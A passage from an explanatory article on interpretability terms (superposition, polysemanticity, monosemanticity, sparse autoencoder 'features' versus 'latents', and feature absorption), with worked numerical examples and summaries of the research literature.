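L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

This adds up the squared errors over all inputs and features, multiplying each by the feature's importance, *I*. An error on a feature of importance 2 adds twice as much to the total as the same error on a feature of importance 1.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. The network can give the features opposite directions, 1 and −1. If only feature A is active, with a value of 1, the network stores 1. The scores are then 1 for A and −1 for B, and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the output matches the input exactly. The same happens if only B is active. If both are active with a value of 1, they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both.

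Whether this arrangement helps depends on how often the two features are active together. If each is active half the time, both are active on a quarter of inputs, but if each is active 1% of the time, both are active on only one input in 10,000, and sharing causes almost no error. The ReLU is essential because without it the −1 would remain as an error. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

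In their first experiments, they trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network stored the five most important features at right angles and ignored the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in opposite pairs like A and B. At higher sparsity, the arrangements became more complicated and eventually included the most important features.

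The changes between arrangements were often abrupt. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the share of a dimension each feature took up clustered at particular fractions: a half for opposite pairs, two-thirds for triangles, and two-fifths for pentagons. The researchers thought this geometry might be partly peculiar to the toy model.

### Five features in two dimensions

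In the pentagon arrangement, five features share a two-dimensional space, and their directions are arrows of length 1 spaced 72° apart. The dot product of two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for arrows two steps apart.

If feature 1 is active with a value of 1, the scores for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU would remove the negative scores but leave two false readings of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 removes those too, but lowers the correct reading to 0.69. The table shows what happens when two features are active.

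| Active features | Scores for features 1 to 5 | After the bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

Neighbouring features reinforce each other, and the reading is exactly right. But features 1 and 3 erase each other and produce a false reading of feature 2, which lies between them and isn't active.

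When Elhage and colleagues trained a network that formed a regular pentagon, each feature was active on 5% of inputs. At that rate, about 20% of inputs have exactly one active feature, while only about 1% have exactly two that aren't neighbours. The network is therefore rarely wrong in this way, and in return it represents five features instead of two. The example leaves out that feature values in the real networks varied between 0 and 1, so a bias of −0.31 would wipe out any lone feature with a value below 0.31. The trained networks instead used only a slight negative bias and made their arrows a little longer to compensate.

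If the two dimensions are neurons and feature 1 lies along the first neuron, that neuron's outputs for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so it responds to all five. Superposition explains polysemanticity because, when there are more features than neurons, some neurons have to respond to more than one feature.

In this model, though, the choice of neurons is arbitrary, because anyone could rotate the whole pentagon without changing the output. Real layers often apply a function such as ReLU to each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' directions special. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the middle layer, many neurons did line up with single features. Neurons became polysemantic as the features grew sparser, and some networks contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons. The added ReLU wasn't useful for the task, which was only to copy the input,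 so the researchers also trained networks to calculate absolute values. With 100 features and 40 neurons, those networks still produced useful approximations, so superposition can support calculation as well as storage.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A polysemantic neuron is not necessarily evidence of superposition. In the forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, Chan (2024) distinguishes polysemanticity, the observation, from superposition, a proposed explanation for it. He wrote the post after two conversations with people who had assumed that polysemanticity and superposition were the same thing.

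The simplest counterexample needs only two neurons and two features. Let feature A have the direction (0.71, 0.71) and feature B the direction (0.71, −0.71), as if two neuron-aligned features had been rotated by 45°. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But A's score along B is 0.71 × 0.71 − 0.71 × 0.71 = 0, so the features don't interfere. There are no more features than dimensions, and rotating the space back gives each feature its own neuron again. No rotation could do this for the five arrows of the pentagon.

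Chan gives a more natural case, a network that multiplies two numbers, *x* and *y*. The network can use the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, with some neurons responding to x + y and others to x − y. A researcher who varied *x* and *y* one at a time would find that a neuron responds to both and might call it polysemantic, though the problem has only two dimensions. One could also say that x + y is the real feature and that the neuron responds to it alone. Chan has some sympathy with this view, which implies that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends partly on which features the researcher has in mind, as with the scuba diver and the turtle.

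Chan also considers networks that don't represent features as directions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that in a network with functions like ReLU, lengthening an activation vector without changing its direction can switch later neurons on or off. Direction alone may therefore not determine a vector's effect on the rest of the network. A network could also memorize data as arbitrary binary patterns with no meaningful features, though Chan thinks the known mathematical examples are too contrived to arise from training.

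Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity*, describe another cause, which they call incidental polysemanticity. Networks start training with random weights, so two unrelated features may initially have their strongest connection to the same neuron by chance. If each of 100 features landed at random on one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron. Lecomte and colleagues used theory and experiments to show that training can preserve this sharing even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Pressures that can do this include regularization (a penalty that discourages large weights or activations) and random noise in the neurons.

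Lecomte and colleagues posted *Incidental polysemanticity* on LessWrong as a preliminary report, asking for feedback, and also presented the work at an ICLR workshop. They present their account as an addition to superposition, since both could operate in the same network.

The remedy for polysemanticity depends on its cause. A rotation is enough for features that are merely out of line with the neurons. A different starting point or training method might remove incidental polysemanticity with little loss of performance. Superposition is harder to remove because it improves the network's performance. Elhage and colleagues expected that a network without it would perform considerably worse for a given number of neurons. Chan complains that researchers often propose to solve superposition with methods for "disentangling" representations, which usually assume a small number of underlying factors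 and so address only the easier problem.

He acknowledged that he had no clear example of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and he thought superposition probably explained a substantial part of what researchers see. He also passed on a remark by Jason Gross that may explain some of the confusion. In quantum mechanics, "superposition" means that a state doesn't line up with the quantities an observer measures, which is closer to polysemanticity than to the meaning the term was given in 2022.

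### Recent uses of the two terms

Later papers disagree on the explanation, and some don't separate it from the observation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, attributes polysemantic neurons to superposition and to limits on what a layer can represent. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains them without relying on a shortage of dimensions. It describes one neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another that responds to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. It argues that linear algebra should lead us to expect such neurons, since a network can store the same concepts along many different sets of axes and behave identically. It concedes that functions applied to each neuron push meaning towards single neurons to some extent. *Neurons Speak in Ranges*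 (2025) lists several causes, including limited capacity and the chance effects that Lecomte and colleagues found.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) changes the meaning of "monosemantic" instead. In it, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson study toy versions of networks that send each input to only a few of their parts, called experts. They note that neurons stay polysemantic if features are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons, but for brevity they use "more monosemantic" to mean "with less superposition". By that usage, the two features rotated by 45° would count as fully monosemantic, even though both neurons respond to both of them.

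Chaudhari and colleagues compared toy networks with 100 features and the same total size. Their main result was that networks with more experts stored fewer features per dimension, which confirms a 2022 prediction by Elhage and colleagues that networks with experts should have less superposition. Ordinary networks still reconstructed their inputs somewhat better. A reader who took "more monosemantic" in its usual sense would think that individual neurons had become easier to interpret, but these measurements can't show that.

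Other researchers have tried to measure polysemanticity, which requires deciding when two things are unrelated. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* distinguishes a "faceted" neuron, which might respond to knives, forks and spoons, from a polysemantic one that responds to dice and poetry, but describes the distinction as subjective. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses another model to make this judgement. The method sorts the examples that activate a neuron into two clusters, represents each cluster's meaning as a vector, and gives the neuron a higher score the more the two vectors diverge. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) adds a causal check, finding that inserting image patches that match a neuron's supposed concepts raised its activation more than inserting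 random or mismatched ones.

The measure in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* is much looser. It counts a neuron in GPT-2 as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active neurons for more than one class of text. For the two classes of IMDB, a collection of positive and negative film reviews, these sets of most active neurons overlapped by over 60%. Chance would produce an overlap of 30%. A neuron that responded to film reviews in general would also count as polysemantic, though its meaning might be simple. None of these measures tests for superposition, because none counts features.

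### Evidence from large models

There is good evidence that polysemantic neurons are common in language models. Chan cites a project in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Only 5,203 neurons, or about 1.7%, had an explanation that accounted for more than half of the variation in their activity. Some of the others may have had a single meaning that GPT-4 failed to describe, but such failures are unlikely to account for nearly all of them.

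The evidence for superposition is less direct, because superposition requires both that features correspond to directions and that there are more features than dimensions. A test on a network trained to play the board game Othello supports the first claim. Earlier researchers could read the state of the board from the network's activations with a small neural network, but not by looking for a direction for each square's colour, which seemed to be evidence against the claim. Olah suggested that the network might be using different features, and Neel Nanda found that it represented each square as "mine" or "my opponent's" instead of black or white. These features did correspond to directions. When Nanda changed the activations along them to represent a different position, the network played moves that were legal in that position. The prediction could easily have failed, which makes its success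 more convincing, but the network was small and the experiment didn't count its features.

The claim that models have more features than dimensions rests partly on an argument about capacity. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people who are only modestly well known, including some of the researchers, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. If a model has a feature for each such person, it has many features that are almost never active together, and the toy model used superposition under that condition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports more direct observations, in which small groups of polysemantic neurons identified a concept much more cleanly than any one of them did. This fits superposition well, but features that were not aligned with individual neurons could produce the same pattern even without superposition.

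The toy model also links superposition to adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a network give the wrong answer. As superposition formed, the toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to them, because an attacker could exploit the interference between features. Szegedy and colleagues had reported adversarial examples in the same 2013 paper as their random directions, without connecting the two. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much of real networks' vulnerability comes from superposition, because there are other good explanations.

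Researchers have since used sparse autoencoders to extract more interpretable directions from a layer than it has dimensions. This is probably the strongest evidence that large models use superposition, but the researcher decides in advance how many directions the autoencoder can learn, and there is no list of a language model's true features to check them against, as there is for a toy model.

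## Monosemanticity: from a description of neurons to a research goal

In the 2020 glossary, the opposite of "polysemantic" was "pure". Olah and colleagues defined a pure feature as one that responds to a single latent variable, one of the hidden factors that make inputs differ. They hoped to get pure features either by "unfolding" a trained network to separate the features mixed in its polysemantic neurons, or by training networks without such neurons.

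By 2022 researchers were writing "monosemantic" instead. The word combines the Greek for "single" and "sign", and is close to "monosemous", which Arora and colleagues had used for words. The new word slightly shifted the idea, because purity, as the glossary defined it, depends on how the inputs vary, while having one meaning depends partly on whether somebody can state that meaning. Most later tests have checked whether somebody can.

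Elhage and colleagues opened their 2022 paper on superposition with an ideal image classifier, in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red. Two months later, in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tried to build networks closer to that ideal. The adjective "monosemantic", used for single neurons, had become the noun "monosemanticity", a property that a whole network could have to varying degrees.

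### Engineering monosemantic neurons

Jermyn and his co-authors created artificial data with 512 features, about eight of them active in each input. They compressed each input into 64 numbers and trained a small network to recover the original 512 values. Since they had chosen the features, they could measure monosemanticity directly. They switched on one feature at a time and divided each neuron's strongest response by the sum of all its positive responses. A neuron that responds to a single feature scores 1. The neuron in the pentagon example, with responses of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, would score 1 ÷ 1.62, or about 0.62. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999, a threshold they called arbitrary.

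Networks trained at different speeds reached the same accuracy with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In one network, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two each, and the other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. Giving every neuron a negative bias at the start, so that weak inputs didn't activate it, also pushed training towards monosemantic solutions. But these networks had 1,024 neurons for 512 features, and if the superposition hypothesis is right, language models have far fewer neurons per feature.

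Anthropic's researchers, who by then included Jermyn, gave up on this approach the following year. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report that the equal accuracy seemed to be specific to the toy task. They had also trained models in which only one neuron activated at a time, which rules out superposition, but individual neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain why using a model with one neuron, which is either on or off. Four situations, A to D, are equally common, and a different word follows each. A language model's training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word.

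- If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain of the right word a quarter of the time. Otherwise it has to choose among three words, with a loss of ln 3. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to choose between two words. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training favours the polysemantic neuron because it gives the lower loss. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to a model's design would not produce fully monosemantic language models. So they took Olah's other option, which was to leave the model as it was and look for monosemantic units in its activations.

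### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The first, the encoder, turns an activation vector *x* into a longer list of numbers, *f*. Each number is the activation of one unit, which researchers now often call a latent, though the Anthropic papers call it a feature. The second layer, the decoder, gives each latent a direction and rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation:

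f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here *Wₑ* and *W_d* are the weights of the encoder and decoder, *bₑ* and *b_d* are constants, and *x̂* is the rebuilt vector. Training adjusts all four to make the following loss small, on average over many activation vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total activation of the latents. The researcher sets the penalty's strength, λ.

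The photograph in the two-neuron example has activation vector (3, 4). An autoencoder with three latents, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), can rebuild this vector exactly by giving the first two latents activations of 3 and 4, or by giving the third an activation of 5. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training pushes the autoencoder toward using one latent.

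The encoder has to produce this result in a single step. The third latent could, for instance, multiply both inputs by 2.5, add them and subtract 12.5, which gives 5 for (3, 4) but 0 for the other photograph, (5, 0). The first latent could subtract 0.75 times the second input from the first, which gives 0 for (3, 4) and 5 for (5, 0). A latent's encoder weights can therefore differ from the direction the latent adds back.

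The autoencoder could have avoided the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, so Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of each direction at 1. They also restarted latents that stopped activating during training, using inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. More powerful methods for finding features exist, but the researchers worried that these might find features the language model itself couldn't access.

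The loss rewards accuracy and sparsity, and it contains no term for meaning. Someone still has to work out what each latent responds to, either by reading the texts that activate it or by asking a language model to. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, adapted the method that OpenAI had used to explain the neurons of GPT-2:

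1. They ran the model on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each and recorded the latent's activation on every token.
2. They gave GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments that activated the latent most and asked for an explanation.
3. They gave GPT-3.5 the explanation and ten other fragments, and asked it to predict the activation on each token. Five of these fragments activated the latent strongly, and five were random fragments in which it activated at least somewhere.
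4. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

### Results in small models

Cunningham and colleagues worked in parallel with the Anthropic team, and the two groups published within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2023. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Both the model and the autoencoders were much larger than those in the 2023 papers.

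| Model | Activations studied | Number of latents | Who judged the latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M (2023) | Mainly the residual stream | Twice the number of dimensions, in the main comparison | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 |
| One-layer transformer (2023) | A layer of 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072, with most analysis on 4,096 | One of the researchers, and Claude |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | Residual stream, halfway through the model | About 1, 4 and 34 million | Mainly Claude 3 Opus |

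The Pythia study of sparse autoencoders appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. Its title refers to "highly interpretable features", and the paper also calls them monosemantic, treating the two qualities as nearly the same. On average, the autoencoders' latents had much higher interpretability scores than random directions, single dimensions of the residual stream, and directions from two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

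The phrase "highly interpretable" fit the average latent better than it fit some individual ones. The paper lists the first five latents from one layer, in arbitrary order. The highest-scoring explanation, for a latent that responds mainly to the number 5, scored 0.57. Another, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so its predictions were slightly worse than chance. The reconstructions also lost information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations of one layer of Pythia-70M with the reconstructed ones, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among.

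They also found similar scores for autoencoders with fewer latents than the layer had dimensions, so good scores are not evidence that the layer holds more features than dimensions. As they varied λ, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no point that stood out. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break up the activations.

Bricken and colleagues used much more data, training each autoencoder on about eight billion activation vectors from a very small transformer. Jermyn rated a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The scale ran from 0 to 14 and combined his confidence in an interpretation, its specificity, and how well it matched both the text that activated the unit and the words the unit made more likely. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he couldn't form a hypothesis. This is a large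 difference, but it comes from only 162 units, all rated by one of the researchers.

Claude also predicted the activations of latents better than those of neurons. In a separate test, it had to judge from an explanation of a latent or neuron whether that unit made a given word more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers studied a few latents in more detail, choosing ones that were easy to check. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is 98% where the latent is strongly active and 25% where it is barely active. Turning the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and no single neuron behaved similarly.

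Neel Nanda, whom the team had invited to comment, reproduced the core results on another one-layer model. But more than half of his latents activated very rarely, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder weights. He couldn't work out what they responded to.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues showed that the method could find interpretable latents in a large model, which many people had doubted. But 65% of the 34 million latents in their largest autoencoder never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. Fewer than 300 latents were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activations.

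The team first asked Claude 3 Opus to rate, from 0 to 3, how well the text that activated each of four latents matched its description. These latents had simple descriptions, and one was for the Golden Gate Bridge. Text that activated a latent strongly matched its description well. The bridge latent also activated more weakly on text about other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. Randomly chosen latents scored higher on this scale than randomly chosen neurons, and Claude predicted their activations more accurately. When the researchers held the bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, so the latent affected the output in a way that fitted its label.

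These tests measure specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the latent is active. Templeton and colleagues found it much harder to measure sensitivity, which is whether the latent is active when the concept is present. A latent can be monosemantic without being sensitive. For example, the Arabic latent in the smaller model did not respond to the prefix "al-" because another latent did. Someone monitoring a model for a concept needs both specificity and sensitivity.

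### What the scores leave out

A high score on a latent's strongest examples does not show that the latent responds to only one thing. Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on apostrophes and 3 on Korean text. Its 20 strongest fragments all contain apostrophes, so GPT-4 explains it as an apostrophe detector. Suppose also that scoring uses five strong fragments, each with one apostrophe, and five random fragments, each with one Korean token, and that the latent is inactive on the other 630 tokens. The explanation misses half of the tokens that activate the latent, but the correlation is still 0.96 because the larger activations dominate it. If scoring used only the random fragments, the explanation would miss every activation.

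When Cunningham and colleagues scored their latents on random fragments alone, the scores fell considerably, although the latents still beat the alternatives. They argue that this test is too harsh because a small random sample contains few strong activations. Bricken and colleagues dealt with this problem by sampling evenly across the whole range of activations. They found that weaker activations fitted the explanations less well, and they acknowledge that there may be some polysemanticity in that range. Templeton and colleagues respond that the strongest activations have the most effect on the model's output. This is a good reason to care less about weak activations, but it doesn't make the latent monosemantic.

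Better sampling can't settle what counts as a single concept. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to misspelled variable names, division by zero and invalid inputs in several programming languages, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. Templeton and colleagues call it a code error latent. Someone without that concept might have called it polysemantic, just as the scuba-diver neuron looked polysemantic until somebody thought of "something underwater".

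Whether a latent counts as monosemantic also depends on the size of the autoencoder. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. With 4,096, they found three: one mainly for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. They call this feature splitting and attribute it to the model having many similar features, which a small autoencoder merges. If so, the single base64 latent was monosemantic only at a coarse level of description. They suggest there may be no correct number of features to find.

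### The random-network test

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether good scores on these metrics show that a model has learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on trained Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, on the same models before training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector for every token, so a repeated word got a different vector each time.

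For each autoencoder, they picked 100 latents at random. A language model wrote an explanation for each latent, then judged whether highlighted tokens in new examples had activated it. Across model sizes and layers, the scores for the random networks were far closer to those for the trained networks than to the control. The control's lower scores show that the method did not rate everything highly.

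A random network can do well because it still turns the same word into a similar vector each time, which lets a latent pick out that word. One latent from an untrained model responds to the token "trainers", whether it refers to people, simulators for training medical staff, or sports shoes. This latent is monosemantic if one counts tokens but polysemantic if one counts meanings.

Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, and found a difference between the random and trained networks that the average scores did not show. In the random networks, latents at every depth tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these latents still had good explanations.

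Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their transformer. They also found many single-token latents, but could make little sense of the rest, and concluded that training had created richer structure. The two results are compatible because the 2023 team looked for complex latents that made sense, while Heap and colleagues compared averages, which simple latents can raise. Evidence about a latent's effects, such as the loss of accuracy on Arabic text, is also less vulnerable to this challenge than interpretability scores are, because the autoencoder isn't trained on those effects and a random network has no useful predictions to damage.

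The paper first appeared as "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites it under that title. The early version suggested that the method offers limited insight into what a model computes. The later version makes the narrower claim that high average scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found learned computations. It also states that autoencoders may still capture more in trained models.

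Even the narrower claim is a problem for monosemanticity as a goal. A latent that responds only to the word "papers" is monosemantic, but it reveals almost nothing about what a model has learned. Heap and colleagues therefore want measures of how much a latent matters to the model's computation, with random networks as a standard comparison. In 2025, OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, returning to the older plan of building a simpler model from the start.

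## Feature: one word for three things, and the move to "latent"

In ordinary machine learning, a feature is a number that describes an input. For a program that predicts house prices, the features might be floor area and the number of rooms. A neural network calculates more numbers from its inputs, and people call the results learned features. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) still uses the word this way, more or less interchangeably with "activation", "neuron" and "dimension". A feature in this sense doesn't have to mean anything. The paper reserves "interpretable feature" for one whose values show whether a single concept is present.

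The 2020 glossary's definition is nearly as broad. Olah and colleagues define a feature as "a scalar function of the input", which covers anything that takes an image and returns one number. They add that the features in their essay are directions, and often single neurons. By this definition, unit 55, the cat-and-car neuron, is a feature, and so is every weighted combination of neurons, which means even a layer with two neurons has infinitely many features.

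The essay's claim that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks needs a narrower meaning of "feature", since infinitely many overlapping directions can't all be fundamental units. The glossary defines a "meaningful feature" as one that genuinely responds to a property people can articulate, such as a curve or a floppy ear. After thousands of hours of studying neurons, Olah and colleagues believed that the features in networks are typically meaningful. That claim needed evidence, whereas any direction was a feature by definition. Two years later, "Toy Models of Superposition" used "feature" alone in the narrower sense.

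### Three working definitions

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature", looking for one that covered all the interpretable properties researchers had seen neurons and word vectors respond to.

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature. Suppose one number measures how much an image looks like a cat, and another how much it looks like a car. Their sum and difference are also functions of the image, so this definition counts them as features too. Elhage and colleagues regard cat and car as features but the sum and difference as mixtures of features. They also think features are special because the same ones form reliably in different models, which the broad definition ignores. Under that definition, it would be hard to say what is wrong with a polysemantic neuron, because its whole mixed response would count as one feature.

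Another option is to define a feature as the presence of a concept that people can understand. This includes curves and dog snouts, but excludes anything that nobody understands yet. For example, AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might have discovered an important chemical structure that no chemist would recognize at first. The 2020 essay gives a milder, real example: some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other. These neurons confused the researchers until somebody realized that they help detect the edges of objects, especially against an out-of-focus background. On a strict reading of the definition, the neurons would not have been detecting a feature until then.

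While writing, Elhage and colleagues thought of a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. This definition includes properties that people don't understand. It excludes the sum of cat and car, as long as large networks don't give the sum its own neuron. Under this definition, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars is responding to two features, because a larger network would presumably have a neuron for each.

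Elhage and colleagues concede that this definition is slightly circular, and in a footnote they describe a more practical problem. Researchers can confirm that curves are a feature by finding curve detectors in many models above a certain size. But they have only hypothesized most of the features they care about, or observed them in superposition, and testing those depends on a larger network that may not exist. Elhage and colleagues expected that even arbitrarily large models might keep many of their features in superposition, although any particular feature should eventually get its own neuron.

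They thought it important not to commit to a definition too early, so they did not settle on one. They cite Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, in which an imaginary class keeps revising its definition of a polyhedron as counterexamples turn up. Their toy experiments did not need a definition, but anyone who applies the results to a real network has to decide what counts as a feature.

### The Golden Gate Bridge example

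Meanwhile, Anthropic's papers on monosemanticity had also begun to use "feature" for the units of sparse autoencoders. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind described the resulting confusion in a short forum post, *'Feature' is overloaded terminology*. He found three senses in common use:

- an attribute of the input, such as the fact that a text is in English
- the pattern of activity that a network uses to represent such an attribute
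- an element of a tool for discovering these patterns, such as one unit of a sparse autoencoder.

Smith made up a sentence that uses "feature" in all three senses, in which a network represents features with linear features, which feature 3242 of an autoencoder recovers well. He called this usage sloppy at best and, at worst, "begging the question", or assuming what one is supposed to show.

For example, Templeton and colleagues called their autoencoder's Golden Gate Bridge unit a feature, which makes it easy to say that Claude 3 Sonnet has a Golden Gate Bridge feature. But that is a claim about Claude, and the unit belongs to a separate network that the researchers trained afterwards. Smith would rather say that a model uses a linear representation for a Golden Gate Bridge feature, and that an SAE latent recovers it well. These are two claims, and either could be false. The model might represent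 the bridge in several ways, only one of which matches the latent. Or the latent might reflect patterns in the text that the model never learned to use, like the latents that Heap and colleagues found in untrained networks.

In this case, amplifying the latent did change Claude's output in a fitting way, but that doesn't prove that Claude relies on the latent's direction alone when it reads about the bridge. With millions of latents, researchers can test only a few individually in this way.

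Smith also gives the example of numbers. One can ask whether a network has a localized representation of numbers and, if so, where it is, how many dimensions it takes up and whether it has a geometric structure. Whether a latent in a particular autoencoder describes that representation well is a separate question. For instance, a network could represent numbers along a curve through several dimensions without any single latent matching the whole curve.

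One reader suggested calling the units "atoms". Another objected that feature splitting shows they aren't atomic, and the first reader withdrew the idea. Smith replied that the choice of word mattered less than making the distinction.

### Gemma Scope adopts "latent"

Smith's team had already changed its terminology in August 2024. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. It calls the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the conceptual features that supposedly make up a model's activations. A footnote says that earlier work normally used "feature" for both, and cites two papers by members of the same team. The introduction still uses the old term, counting more than 30 million "learned features", though it notes that many probably overlap.

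Training the collection took over a fifth as much computation as training GPT-3. Few university groups could have paid for that, but anyone could download the results, and those who did probably picked up the new word too. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used the Gemma Scope autoencoders in *A is for Absorption* and explained in a footnote that they were following Gemma Scope's terminology. They say "latent" to avoid overloading "feature", which they reserve for human-interpretable concepts that an autoencoder may capture.

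The two groups agree on "latent" but define "feature" slightly differently. For Lieberum and colleagues, features are whatever makes up the model's activations, whether or not people can understand it. Chanin and colleagues' definition would exclude the unfamiliar chemical structure in AlphaFold. Smith's proposal also leaves "feature" with two meanings: an attribute of the input and the network's representation of that attribute.

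"Latent" and "feature" almost swapped meanings between the 2020 glossary and the 2024 papers. In the glossary, a pure feature responds to a latent variable. In the 2024 papers, the latent is the unit that responds, and the feature is what it is supposed to respond to.

### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues tested latents on a feature anyone can check, the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name first letters, and recorded its activations. For comparison, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a direction in the activations to detect each letter. They then picked the latent that best matched each probe. These latents identified first letters less well than the probes did in every autoencoder.

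One latent appeared to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where a score of 1 means that a detector catches every such word and responds to nothing else. But it did not activate on the word "short". The model could spell "short", and the probe classified it correctly, so the information was present. A different latent activated instead, one that responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT".

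This second latent carried the information about S. The main latent's direction was about five times as similar to the probe's, but the second latent activated about five times as strongly, so the two contributed similar amounts. Turning off the second latent affected the model's preference for the letter S far more than turning off any other latent did. When the researchers removed the S direction from this latent and repeated the experiment, the effect disappeared. They call this feature absorption, because the more specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

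Absorption follows from the penalty that makes the autoencoder sparse. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction *s* and "short" has the direction *t*, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. In this simplified model, the activation vector is *s* + *t* for "short" and *s* for any other word with S. An autoencoder with two latents can rebuild both vectors perfectly in either of these ways:

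- **Separate latents.** The latents have the directions *s* and *t*. Both have an activation of 1 on "short", which makes a total of 2.
- **Absorption.** The latents have the directions *s* and *s* + *t*. On "short", only the second is active, with an activation of 1.

The encoder can switch the first latent off for "short" by giving it the weights *s* − *t*. Its activation is then 1 for other words with S and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". If 9% of tokens are other words with S and 1% are "short", the average total activation is 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11 with separate latents and 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 with absorption. Both solutions reconstruct the input equally well, so training favours absorption for its lower total activation.

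Chanin and colleagues proved this for any case in which the specific feature occurs only with the general one. Their proof allows the second latent's direction to be longer than 1, but many autoencoders fix the length at 1. In those, the latent would need an activation of about 1.41 on "short", which is still less than 2. They also trained an autoencoder on artificial data with four known features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only with another. If the general feature varied in strength, or the specific one sometimes occurred alone, absorption was partial, and the general latent usually activated weakly instead of not at all.

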